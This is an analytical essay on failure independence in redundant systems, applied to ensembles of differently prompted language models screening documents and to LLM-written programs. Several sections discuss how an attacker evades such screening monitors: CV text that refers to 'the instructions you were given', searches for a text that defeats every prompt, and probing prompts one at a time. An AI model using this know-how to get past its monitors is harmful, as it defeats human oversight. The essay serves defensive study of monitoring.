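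For groups of more than two versions, the benefit of diversity depends on how their outputs are combined. Littlewood and Miller prove that when any version can veto and the methods are equally good, it is best to spread the versions across the methods as evenly as possible, so five copies would be split two, two and one among three prompts. They found no comparably simple rule for a majority vote of three, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that diversity can do harm there.

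For example, suppose three separate slices of documents each make up 1% of the total. Prompt A always fails on the first and second slices, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third. Each prompt fails on 2% of documents, but two of the three are wrong on every slice, so a majority vote fails on 3%. Three identical copies of A would fail on only 2%. A veto among A, B and C would never fail, because one of them is right on each slice.

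There is little evidence that negative covariance occurs in practice. Littlewood and Miller found positive correlation in the data from the missile programs and negative correlation in data from programs in which experimenters had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case contrived and say nobody could currently justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. Early evidence on prompts is discouraging. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that the prompting strategy had a negligible effect on how often generated programs failed together, while the choice of model had the largest effect.

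Bishop describes a clearer case of negative dependence, though its mechanism deserves some suspicion. Researchers took early versions of a reactor protection program and switched on individual faults in pairs. Some pairs failed together far more often than independence predicts, and others far less often. In the strongly negative pairs, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so the two programs were never wrong together.

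A strict prompt and a lenient one could show the same pattern. If the strict one errs only by blocking harmless documents and the lenient one only by passing unsafe ones, their failures never coincide. But the strict prompt already catches every unsafe document, so adding the lenient one catches no more. An operator who cares about missed attacks should therefore compute the covariance over unsafe documents alone.

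### When somebody chooses the input

So far, x has arrived at random. Now suppose an applicant writes a document in order to get past both prompts. How often such documents turn up in ordinary use no longer matters. With a veto, a chosen document gets through with probability θA(x)·θB(x), and the applicant looks for the text that makes this product largest:

attacker's best success rate = maximum of θA(x)·θB(x) over all findable x

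The word "findable" matters because a text that would defeat every prompt poses no danger if nobody can find it with the time, skill and access they have.

Suppose prompts A and B, besides having separate weak slices, each miss the same kind of document 90% of the time. If that kind makes up one in a million documents in ordinary use, it raises the joint failure rate by less than 0.0001 percentage points, and the covariance remains negative. An operator who tests 100,000 ordinary documents has only about a one in ten chance of seeing any documents of this kind. An attacker who knows about them gets past both prompts 81% of the time.

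The separate weak slices are of little use to the attacker by comparison. Someone who submitted ordinary unsafe documents at random would get one past both prompts after about 1,700 attempts. Sending that document again would work only about 0.4% of the time, because the first success would be mostly luck, compared with four times out of five for the rare kind.

The two samples are still independent on the attacker's document, since 81% is 90% of 90%. Independence gives little protection here because each sample misses the text 90% of the time. With five such prompts, a veto still lets the text through 59% of the time, and a majority vote 99%. If each prompt missed the text only half the time, the veto would let it through on about 3% of attempts, and an attacker who could resubmit it freely would need 22 attempts for an even chance of getting it through.

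A new prompt therefore helps only to the extent that it catches texts the other prompts miss. Suppose four prompts each miss the attacker's best text 90% of the time, so that it passes a veto 66% of the time. Adding a fifth prompt lowers that to 59% if it also misses the text 90% of the time, but to about 3% if it misses the text only 5% of the time, in which case the attacker has to look for a different text. The fifth prompt's accuracy on ordinary documents doesn't reliably predict how often it will miss the attacker's text.

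The mathematics does not guarantee that any text has a high θ under every prompt, but even very diverse models can all fail on the same ordinary question. Chen compared 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted half that share. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Still, nobody had chosen the problems to make all 67 models fail at once, and the copies in a prompt ensemble have far more in common than those models do because they share every weight.

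### Redundancy against deliberate attack

Long before this, security engineers debated whether redundancy helps against deliberate attacks. A common objection was that anyone who can defeat one copy of a defence can defeat two. Littlewood and Strigini replied in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004) that the answer depends on the threat, and that working it out requires probability.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies to deliberate attacks, though some specialists rejected it on the grounds that such attacks are not random. "Deliberate" describes how a failure comes about, but the attacker is still unsure about the system, and the owner is still unsure who will attack, when and how. The owner therefore needs probabilities as degrees of belief, even where there are no past frequencies to count. Littlewood and Strigini concede that estimates will be poor for a one-off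 attack by a hostile government, and much better for vandalism by large crowds. They add that attacks differ from accidents because once somebody has discovered a hole, intruders may use it intensively until the owner closes it. The time to the first successful intrusion is therefore a better measure than an average rate.

Their main example is the set of thirteen root name servers that direct traffic on the internet, any one of which can keep the service going. Fires and floods at different sites are nearly independent, so they are very unlikely to disable all thirteen. Physically attacking every site takes close to thirteen times the effort of attacking one. But an attacker who floods the servers with traffic from hijacked computers can disable them all with little more effort than disabling one. Guessing a separate password for each server takes thirteen times the effort of guessing one,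 but if all the servers run software with the same back door, breaking into all of them takes hardly more effort than breaking into one. If corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole set, extra servers only give the attacker more places to attack.

Differently prompted copies of one model are like servers with different passwords if an attack has to match the wording of each prompt, but like servers with a common back door if the attack exploits something in the shared weights. We can't tell which comparison is right by counting the prompts.

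Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of seeking diversity. With separation, designers keep the parts from influencing one another, and at best the parts fail independently. With forced diversity, they make the parts differently, which could in principle produce negatively correlated failures. With tailored diversity, they know what each part is bad at and choose the others to be strongest against the threats it is most likely to miss. Giving a model five personas is forced diversity, and it becomes tailored only if the operator knows which attacks each persona misses.

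To show how a designer might use such knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini consider two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for hostile activity. Littlewood and Miller's formula still applies, where each x is now an attack, weighted by the probability that it will be the next one. The two detectors with the best individual records therefore may not make the best pair. Nobody can know θ for every possible attack, so Littlewood and Strigini sort attacks into types and measure how often each detector misses each type. For each type, the rate at which both detectors miss the same attack can't exceed the better detector's miss rate. This upper limit holds whether or not the detectors fail independently.

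Applied to two screening prompts, with invented figures, this looks as follows.

| Type of attack | Share of past attacks | Missed by prompt A | Missed by prompt B | Upper limit on both missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders hidden in plain text | 90% | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| Orders written in a code | 10% | 60% | 5% | 5% |

Prompt A alone would miss 7.8% of past attacks, prompt B alone 27.5%, and the pair at most 2.3%. The limits still apply if the mix of attacks changes. If every attacker switched to coded orders, prompt A alone would miss 60% of attacks, and the pair at most 5%.

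The protection fails when an attacker chooses within a type, because the 5% is an average over coded orders and a particular order may defeat both prompts every time. Littlewood and Strigini suggest making the types narrow enough that at least one detector has a practically constant θ within each. That detector's miss rate would then be an upper limit for every attack of that type, including the one the attacker chooses. This may be realistic for a network detector that recognises a fixed signature, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish it for free text, since a small change of wording can change a model's answer. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that attackers control the mix of attacks. They provide a way to organise measurements but no data of their own.

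Tuning can undo tailored diversity when every prompt is tuned against the same attacks. An operator might test all five prompts against one list of known attacks and revise each prompt until it catches them. Every prompt improves, but the attacks that remain are the ones missing from the list, and no prompt was revised to catch those. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for conventional programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

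### Secret prompts

An operator can respond to an attacker who chooses the input by hiding the prompts. In much the same way, many operating systems randomise where the parts of a program lie in memory, so that an attack relying on a known address fails. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, analysed how much protection such secrets give, and what an operator gains by changing them while the system runs.

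A secret gives no protection against an attack that doesn't depend on it. Randomising memory doesn't stop a malicious database command that exploits the logic of a web application. In a prompt ensemble the secret is the wording of the prompts, and an attacker doesn't need that wording to write a text that exploits a weakness in the model's training under any prompt. Evans and colleagues also describe attacks that trick a program into applying its own secret to the attacker's data. A line in a CV that refers to "the instructions you were given" does something similar, because the model can tell which instructions are meant even though the applicant has never seen them.

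When an attack does depend on the secret, the attacker can guess it or probe for it. Evans and colleagues cite a case in which randomisation left about 65,000 possible positions for a code library, and attackers found the right one in under four minutes on average. Five personas give an attacker far fewer possibilities to try, although a persona's exact wording can vary much more. Whether the exact wording matters to the attacker depends on how well attacks transfer between wordings, which has to be tested.

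In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues used a method that needs no secrets. They ran two variants of one program on the same inputs, with every memory address starting with a 0 in the first variant and a 1 in the second. If an attack supplies a complete address, that address is invalid in at least one variant, which crashes and reveals the attack. In the terms used above, θA(x) or θB(x) is zero for every attack of this class, and knowing exactly how the variants work doesn't help the attacker. They contrast this with N-version programming, which doesn't guarantee that separate teams will avoid common flaws.

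The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that alter only part of an existing address or never use absolute addresses, which can still succeed against both variants. It also requires variants that behave identically on all normal inputs, so that any difference between them signals an attack. Language model samples often disagree about harmless documents, and nobody has identified a property of text that, like the first digit of an address, forces an attack to fail under one of two prompts. Like N-version programming, prompt diversification therefore lacks this guarantee, and the operator hopes that the versions have separate weak points and has to measure whether they do.

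### Prompts drawn at random

The operator can also publish the pool of prompts and keep only the next draw secret. The attacker has to commit to a text first, and the system then picks a prompt at random. If it picks prompt i with probability wᵢ, a text x succeeds with probability Σ wᵢθᵢ(x). The attacker picks the text that maximises this sum and the operator picks the probabilities that minimise the maximum, which makes it a minimax game:

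value of the game = minimum over w of the maximum over x of Σ wᵢθᵢ(x)

The table gives three possible attack texts and their success rates against two prompts.

| Text | Against prompt A | Against prompt B | One prompt, drawn with equal chances | Both prompts, with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 50% | 9% |
| Second | 10% | 90% | 50% | 9% |
| Third | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

If only the first two texts exist, an attacker who knows which prompt is in use succeeds 90% of the time, and drawing the prompt at random cuts this to 50%. Once somebody finds the third text, which beats every prompt, the random draw gives no protection because the attack works whichever prompt is drawn.

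Research on attacks against classifiers supports both points. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that a random mixture of classifiers can improve on any deterministic defence. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) points out that this guarantee assumes an attacker who does not randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) lets both sides randomise and proves that the duality gap is zero, so neither side loses by announcing its probabilities first, as long as the actual draw stays hidden. Against an ideal attacker, an operator playing the best mixture would therefore gain nothing more by hiding the pool. The attacker can still win often when the gap is zero. With the third text available, the game has an equilibrium in which the attacker wins 90% of the time.

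An operator who can run both prompts does better by letting either one veto than by picking one at random, as the last column shows. On any text, the chance that every prompt in a pool fails is at most the average failure rate raised to the number of prompts, which is the chance that the same number of independent random draws from the pool would all fail. Picking at random makes sense mainly when the pool is too large to run in full.

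Drawing a new prompt for each attempt also gives a persistent attacker more chances. Suppose a text defeats only one prompt in a pool of ten, but defeats it every time. If the system draws one prompt at random per attempt, an attacker who keeps resubmitting the text has an 88% chance of getting through within twenty attempts. If the system instead picked one prompt at random and kept it, there would be a 90% chance that the text never got through, but an attacker who found a text that defeated that prompt could reuse it indefinitely.

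### What the search costs

The operator may not need to eliminate every text that defeats all the prompts if finding one takes long enough. Evans and colleagues show that this time depends greatly on what the attacker can learn from a failed attempt. A four-byte key has about 4.3 billion possible values, but an attacker who can confirm one byte at a time needs at most 1,024 probes. Changing the key helps against this byte-by-byte attack only if it happens very often. With a new key every 50 or 100 probes, the attacker's chance of success still climbed quickly above 90%. Against plain guessing, changing the key after every attempt at most doubles the expected time, because it only stops the attacker from ruling out wrong guesses.

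Evans and colleagues draw a similar distinction for combined defences. The search effort for each defence multiplies if the attacker has to break them all at once, but only adds up if the attacker can probe each one separately.

Suppose one wording in a hundred gets past any given prompt, and the five prompts are independent across the wordings an attacker tries. An attacker who sees only the veto's final verdict would need about ten billion attempts. If the system also reveals which prompts led to a rejection, the attacker could find a phrase that works on each prompt in turn, at about a hundred attempts apiece, or roughly 500 in all, provided the phrases still work when combined in one document. An attacker with access to the same model can run this search privately under guessed prompts, without querying the operator's system.

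The figure of ten billion also assumes that wordings that get past one prompt are no more likely than others to get past the next. If the same wordings got past every prompt, a hundred attempts would be enough. Littlewood and Miller's covariance therefore matters again when an attacker has limited time, but here it is calculated over the texts the attacker tries rather than the documents that arrive in ordinary use. The two covariances can have opposite signs. Prompts A and B are weak on different kinds of ordinary documents, but someone who starts from published jailbreaks may mostly try texts that work on both.

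## Programs written by language models under different prompts, models and languages

Knight and Leveson needed 27 students to write the programs for their experiment. Researchers can now repeat it with coding agents. A coding agent is a language model in a harness, which is software that lets the model read files, write and run code, and correct its mistakes. Each finished program always fails on the same inputs, so an experimenter can count coincident failures over a million inputs. The experimenter can also choose the model, programming language and prompt used to write each program.

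In early work, Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024), in *Galápagos*, gave a model an existing function and asked for "different but equivalent" versions, then used a formal checker to discard any that behaved differently. They obtained 234 equivalent variants of 30 functions. The variants guard against compiler bugs, but each one reproduces any mistake in the original function, so the study does not show whether programs written from a specification would fail independently.

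### The missile task again

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to 23 models in five harnesses: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each model wrote one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, 69 in all. The agents also received 15 worked examples, a routine for comparing decimal numbers, and a short instruction that suggested no algorithm.

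Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random acceptance tests. Twelve of the other 21 never produced the required file, five produced programs that crashed, and four produced programs that gave a wrong answer. Shape of Code points out that the agents had no chance to fix a rejected program.

The 48 admitted programs then ran on one million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and the average was 387 failures per program, compared with about 700 for the students' programs. The worst program failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with the 115 such inputs expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson's z statistic for these programs was 29.2.

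The observed count is 3.7 times the prediction, compared with ten times in 1986. This smaller ratio doesn't show that the agents' programs fail more independently than the students' did, because the published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Among the 21 programs that failed at all, 121 pairs have identical failure records. Sixteen programs with the same record would form 120 such pairs, and two others would form one more. The remaining correlations fit two further programs, including the worst, that fail on every input where those sixteen do and on others as well. This reconstruction also matches the published average for groups of three, 130.99 failures, to two decimal places.

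The prediction of 115 is high mainly because the worst program fails so often that its failures would coincide with the others' by chance. Without that program, independence would predict about 31 coincident failures, but the observed count would still be 429, about fourteen times as many. That count treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which eighteen fail. In 1986, no input caused more than eight programs to fail.

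The failures did not divide by language or agent, except that none of Codex's eleven admitted programs failed. Of the eighteen programs that failed, five are in Pascal, five in Python and eight in Rust. Of the 121 identical pairs, 87 are of programs from different harnesses.

### A circle that is too large

The shared failures come from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains the points. Many of the agents' programs instead compute the circumcircle, which passes through all three. If the triangle has an obtuse angle, the circumcircle is larger. Otherwise the two circles are the same. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has radius 5 and the circumcircle has radius 13. If the given radius is 6, these programs wrongly report that the points don't fit.

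Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems too generous to the agents here, because the condition is clear enough. The agents took a geometrical shortcut that doesn't work, much as some of the students did in 1986.

Two other conditions, which concern the angle formed by three points, do contain an ambiguity. The specification doesn't settle whether a program should compare the interior angle with π − ε or the complementary angle with π + ε. The two comparisons give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the comparison routine tolerates an error proportional to the numbers it compares, so the answers can differ very close to the threshold. Programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason. A better specification would prevent these failures, but preventing the larger group of failures would require an explicit warning against using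 the circumcircle.

### What voting still gained

Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Sixty-eight percent of the groups (11,844) never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. No group failed on more than 419 inputs.

Most of this threefold improvement comes from protection against one bad program, which contributes 218 of the 387 average failures. Almost any two other programs outvote the mistakes that only it makes. Without it, a single program averages about 173 failures and a group of three about 123, an improvement of only 1.4 times.

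The vote does little against the circle mistake. A group fails on all 419 inputs whenever it contains at least two of the eighteen affected programs, and 31% of groups do. A single program drawn at random has a 37.5% chance of being affected, so these inputs have a difficulty of about 0.38 in Eckhardt and Lee's terms. Larger groups would do better because this is below one half, but the improvement would be slow. A group of five drawn at random would still have a 27% chance of failing on these inputs.

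As in 1986, some single programs outperformed the average group. These included all eleven Codex programs, but all 48 programs had passed the acceptance tests, so a buyer could not have used those tests to identify Codex's as better.

The experiment covers one specification, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language. All the agents had essentially the same instructions, so the experiment cannot show whether a different prompt would have led some of them to the right circle.

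### A score for failing together

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* varies the prompt as well as the model and language. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, under three prompting strategies. The first prompt only asks for a solution, the second tells the model to reason step by step beforehand, and the third, called "out-of-the-box", asks for unconventional or creative solutions. For each problem, every combination of model, language and strategy produced five programs, for a total of 900.

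The researchers chose the 224 problems from a collection of 1,651, leaving out those that nearly every program solved or that most could not solve at all. They also discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, about 41% of the total. These rules make sense for studying how failures overlap, because programs that never fail provide no information about overlap and programs that always fail necessarily fail together.

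For each pair of programs, the researchers compare the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of the T tests and share O failures, the score is

co-failure score = (O − F₁F₂/T) / √(F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)))

The numerator is the number of shared failures minus the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the number of shared failures if each program's failures fell on random tests. Suppose two programs each fail three tests out of ten. By chance they would share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The score is 3.0 if they share all three failures, about 0.1 if they share one, and −1.3 if they share none.

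On ordinary inputs the mean score was 2.04, and about two thirds of the pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would predict. The score simplifies to φ × √(T − 1), where φ is the failure correlation and T is the number of tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests, so the highest possible score was 3, and a mean of 2.04 corresponds to a φ of about 0.68.

This φ covers only programs that failed at least one test and measures whether they failed the same tests of a single problem, so it is not comparable to the 0.39 that Kohli found among nine judges. Some of the correlation must come from some tests being harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

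### Changing the prompt and changing the model

On average, pairs of programs written under different prompting strategies scored only 0.03 lower than pairs written under the same strategy, while pairs written by different models scored 0.36 lower than pairs written by the same model. Every combination of two strategies scored between 1.98 and 2.08. Combinations of two models ranged from 0.80, for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to 2.40, for two of the weaker models.

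One likely reason is that the prompts hardly changed the code. The researchers measured the programs' similarity with CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax and data flow on a scale from 0 to 1. In C++, two programs from the same model scored 0.76 on average, and two from different models scored 0.55. Using the same prompting strategy raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03. Asking for an unconventional solution therefore produced programs almost as similar to the conventional ones as the conventional ones were to each other. Slightly fewer of these programs were fully correct, 37.8% compared with 40.0% for the plain request.

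Three strategies are a weak test of prompting in general. None of them told the model to use a particular algorithm or to avoid the one it would normally choose. In the talk *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs*, Campos (2026), one of the researchers, summarizes the result as "Prompting has little effect" and lists "diversity-oriented exploration" among future directions.

The difference of 0.03 mostly measures what a new prompt adds when the model has already changed. With twelve models in the pool, roughly eleven in twelve pairs contain programs from different models, whether or not they share a prompt. An operator with a single model needs a different comparison, between two programs that this model wrote under the same prompt and two that it wrote under different prompts.

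Before the screening, each model wrote fifteen programs per problem in each language, five under each of three prompting strategies. Those fifteen programs form 105 pairs, 75 of which have different prompts. The published analysis gives no separate score for those 75 pairs, but the researchers say that their public dataset contains the prompts, code, tests and metrics, which should be enough to calculate one.

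### How much of the possible gain a vote achieves

The same researchers also measure redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected under independence that a majority vote achieves, because an operator cannot judge the value of a vote from a high co-failure score alone. They score a program 1 if it passes every test for its problem and 0 otherwise, and score the vote the same way. The actual gain is the vote's score minus the average score of its members. The available gain is the vote's expected score if each member failed tests at random at its own rate, minus the same average. Effectiveness is the total actual gain across all groups divided by the total available gain.

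Suppose three programs each fail one of ten tests, so none is fully correct and their average score is 0. If their failures were independent, a majority vote would pass a given test with probability 0.972 and all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75. If all three fail the same test, the vote fails it too and gains nothing over the average. If they fail three different tests, the vote passes all ten and gains 1, compared with an expected gain of about 0.75 under independence.

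Across all groups, effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The table separates groups that use a single model, language or prompting strategy from groups that use at least two.

| What varies | Same throughout: three programs | Same throughout: five programs | Mixed: three programs | Mixed: five programs |
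|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The bottom row has the same problem as the co-failure score. A group that shares a prompt reaches 0.41, while a group from one model reaches only 0.27, because a group that shares a prompt usually contains several models.

The same-model groups in the top row can contain programs written under any of the three prompting strategies. If their members are drawn at random from equal numbers for each strategy, about nine in ten groups of three and 99% of groups of five contain at least two different prompts. Most also contain more than one language. The effectiveness values of 0.27 and 0.24 therefore already describe a single model with mixed prompts, which achieves about a quarter of the gain that independence would give. There is no comparison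 with a single model using a single prompt. Effectiveness might be even lower in that case, which would mean that varying the prompts helped somewhat.

Mixing models does not always improve reliability. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least overlap, reached an effectiveness of 0.69 in groups of five. But the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, was right 97% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone. For one pair of weak models, a vote of five programs did worse than a single program. An operator who can identify the best model in advance may gain nothing by adding others. The study left out the largest frontier systems, partly because of cost, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest models now available.

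### A stronger instruction

The prompt also specifies the programming language, and changing the language requires different code. In the contest study, the choice of language mattered more than the prompting strategy but less than the model. In a third study, it mattered a great deal in some cases.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, had 14 models write C, C++, Java and Pascal programs for three older contest problems. They then paired the programs, counting a pair as failing only if both members failed, as when either member has a veto, and calculated how many times less often a pair fails than a single program. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail once in 10,000 tests would form a pair that fails 10,000 times less often than either one alone.

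For a problem called 3n+1, pairing programs with that failure rate from the whole generated pool improved reliability about 3,300-fold, a third of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. For a second problem, Factovisors, pairing programs that fail once in 100,000 tests improved reliability only 119-fold, compared with the 100,000-fold expected under independence.

Pairing C++ with Java on 3n+1 improved reliability by a factor of about 44,000 at a failure rate of one in 20,000. Independence would give 20,000, so the programs must have failed together less often than chance, which is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had allowed for. On Factovisors, the same pairing gave a factor of 349, where independence would give 10,000. Almeida and colleagues warn that the factors become unreliable at very low failure rates, because a single remaining fault can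 dominate the pool. The 3n+1 result therefore shows that using different languages can make programs less likely to fail together on a particular problem, but not how large the effect typically is. In the missile task, the circle mistake appeared in all three languages.

A higher temperature had similarly mixed effects. At the highest of five settings, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, pairs failed 3.5 times less often than single programs on 3n+1 and 4.7 times less often on Factovisors. On the third problem, Factors and Factorials, pairs failed about 1.15 times less often at every setting. Nearly every test for this problem was hard for the generated programs and much easier for programs written by people. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models could not meet particular requirements, such as the exact output format. Raising the temperature also reduced the number of usable Factovisors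 programs, from 3,723 at the lowest setting to 1,964 at the highest.

Pairing a generated program with one written by a person usually reduced coincident failures further. On 3n+1, at a failure rate of one in 10,000, such pairs improved about 6,300-fold, compared with 168-fold for two human programs. Human programs failed about 43% of the time on the 3,725 of 5,000 tests that people found hard, while programs from commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time on the same tests. Temperature made no difference to these mixed pairs.

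Some evidence also suggests that a second copy of the same model can be useful in a different role. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three small services and compared tests written by the model that had built each service with tests written by a verifier that had not seen the builder's conversation. The verifier's tests caught more of the faults, and using a verifier from another provider did not improve detection further. This reverses the ranking found for programs, where changing the model mattered most, but the measure is also different. The builder's programs were correct, and its tests missed faults because they did not cover enough behaviour. A fresh attempt can improve coverage even if it does not fail independently of the first.

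### Hard inputs and hostile ones

The contest study also tested the programs on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. On these cases, the mean co-failure score rose from 2.04 to 3.39, and the share of pairs with a significant overlap rose from 66% to 72%. The researchers conclude that failures become more aligned under difficult conditions.

That increase is smaller than it looks, because the score grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same. There were about 21 edge cases per problem, compared with ten ordinary tests. Dividing each score by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, gives a correlation φ of roughly 0.77 on edge cases and 0.68 on ordinary inputs. If the three screening tests were taken from the ordinary ten, leaving seven, the ordinary figure would be about 0.83 and the increase would disappear. A given correlation is also more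 likely to reach significance with more tests. The overlap on edge cases is high, but these figures don't show that it is much higher than on ordinary inputs.

The advantage of changing models grew more clearly. The difference between same-model and mixed-model pairs went from −0.36 to −0.78, more than the extra tests would explain. The prompting strategy still had little effect.

Edge cases are still a poor substitute for an attack. A language model wrote scripts to generate the tests from the problem descriptions, and some of those scripts were meant to be adversarial in the contest organisers' sense of producing inputs that expose common programming errors. Nobody searched for inputs on which a particular group of programs would fail together. The setup also differs from the CV example, where an applicant can hide instructions in the text the model reads. Here the model reads a problem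 description from a trusted source, and whoever chooses the inputs deals only with the finished program.

A manual inspection of about 650 faulty programs suggests that someone who searched for inputs that cause shared failures could find more overlap than the co-failure scores show. For one problem with a low score, most of the 34 faulty programs had the same underlying fault. The task was to decide whether values on a grid could be connected, and these programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored how the values were arranged. They handled the details differently, so they failed on different test inputs, and the 34 programs produced 16 different patterns of failure. An attacker who understood the common fault could look for an arrangement that makes most of them fail at once.

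## Personas and reworded prompts given to one model

In the study of contest programs, a change of prompting strategy barely altered how often programs failed together, but most of the pairs also came from different models. An operator with one model needs to know what a new prompt adds when nothing else changes. Littlewood and Miller's formula gives a way to measure it. It implies that a mixed pair (one sample under prompt A and one under prompt B) fails together no more often than the average for two As and two Bs. In terms of the prompts' difficulty functions, the difference is exactly

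benefit of mixing = ½ · E[(θA − θB)²]

Suppose prompt A fails 10% of the time on half of the inputs and 30% of the time on the rest, and prompt B does the reverse. Each fails 20% of the time overall. Two samples both fail 5% of the time if they use the same prompt, and 3% of the time if they use different prompts. If the two prompts' failure rates matched on each input, mixing them would not reduce joint failures, however different their answers sounded.

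Most experiments with personas measure accuracy or disagreement instead of this quantity, so their results need some translation.

### Personas chosen to be as different as possible

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the largest of these experiments, testing debate with 23 open models of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own over two more rounds, and then vote. This takes nine answers per question, so they compared each debate with a vote among nine plain samples.

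The researchers wrote 50 extreme personas, among them a Roman imperial jurist, a deep-sea volcanologist and a Zen master who communicates only in koans. To measure the diversity of a team of three personas, they fed each persona's description to the model, averaged the last layer's activations into a vector and scaled the result to length one. A team's diversity score is the determinant of the matrix of cosines between its three vectors. The score is 1 if the vectors are perpendicular and 0 if two of them coincide. For each model, the researchers scored all 19,600 possible teams and tested eleven, ranging from the least to the most diverse.

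The table gives average accuracy over the 23 models, on 100 questions per task.

| Task | One sample | Debate, no personas | Vote among nine plain samples | Debate, most diverse personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Common-sense questions (CSQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |

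Personas made the debates less accurate. The least diverse teams did worst, scoring 4.3 points lower on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CSQA than debates without personas. Accuracy then stayed flat or rose slightly as the teams became more diverse. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that playing any role at all makes small models less accurate, an effect they call a "persona tax". The length of the description explained less than 9% of the variation between personas.

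Ministral-3-8B fell from 72% to 39% on CSQA with the most diverse personas. Without that model, the average loss there would be 3.1 points instead of 4.4. More capable models also lost less. Llama 4 Scout, the largest in the pool, answered four more questions correctly on MMLU and two more on CSQA with diverse personas than with nine plain samples. The loss may therefore not apply to the much stronger models now in use. The researchers also acknowledge that personas suited to the task might behave differently. A security auditor is more relevant to screening documents than a volcanologist is to arithmetic.

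The first-round results are the most relevant to independence because the copies had not yet read one another's answers. In that round, more diverse teams disagreed no more often than less diverse ones. The researchers ranked the teams by diversity and by disagreement within each of the 92 combinations of model and task, and the correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.01.

This ranking of teams by diversity depends on the model's own representation. When the researchers ranked the teams again using a separate model built to compare the meaning of sentences, the two rankings agreed only modestly, with a typical correlation of 0.29. The most diverse teams in the original ranking still scored well above the least diverse ones, at about the 73rd percentile compared with the 7th. Personas can therefore differ clearly in meaning without making a model's first answers differ more.

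### From disagreement to shared errors

A flat rate of disagreement does not settle how often the copies fail together. On a yes/no question, two samples disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so

P(disagree) = p₁ + p₂ − 2·P(both fail)

Suppose two samples disagree on 30% of two-option questions. If each fails 20% of the time, they both fail on 5% of questions, and the failure correlation φ is 0.06. If each fails 25% of the time, they both fail on 10%, and φ is 0.20. Joint failures double even though the disagreement rate is the same. With four or five options, two samples can also disagree when both are wrong.

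Ferreira and colleagues suggest that diverse personas do slightly better than redundant ones because their biases are less correlated, so a vote removes more of them. The flat disagreement gives this explanation little support. The least diverse teams consisted of near-identical characters who judge everything by a single measure, and those characters may be worse at the tasks. The harm done by individual personas varied by 21 percentage points, so this could easily explain the slight difference between teams.

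*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports failure correlations directly. One model played an advocate, a skeptic and a domain expert, who debated whether the evidence supported a statement. Over all the datasets, the failure correlation (φ) was 0.86 between the advocate and the expert, 0.65 between the skeptic and the expert, and 0.52 between the skeptic and the advocate. The average is 0.67, which makes the three personas equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes.

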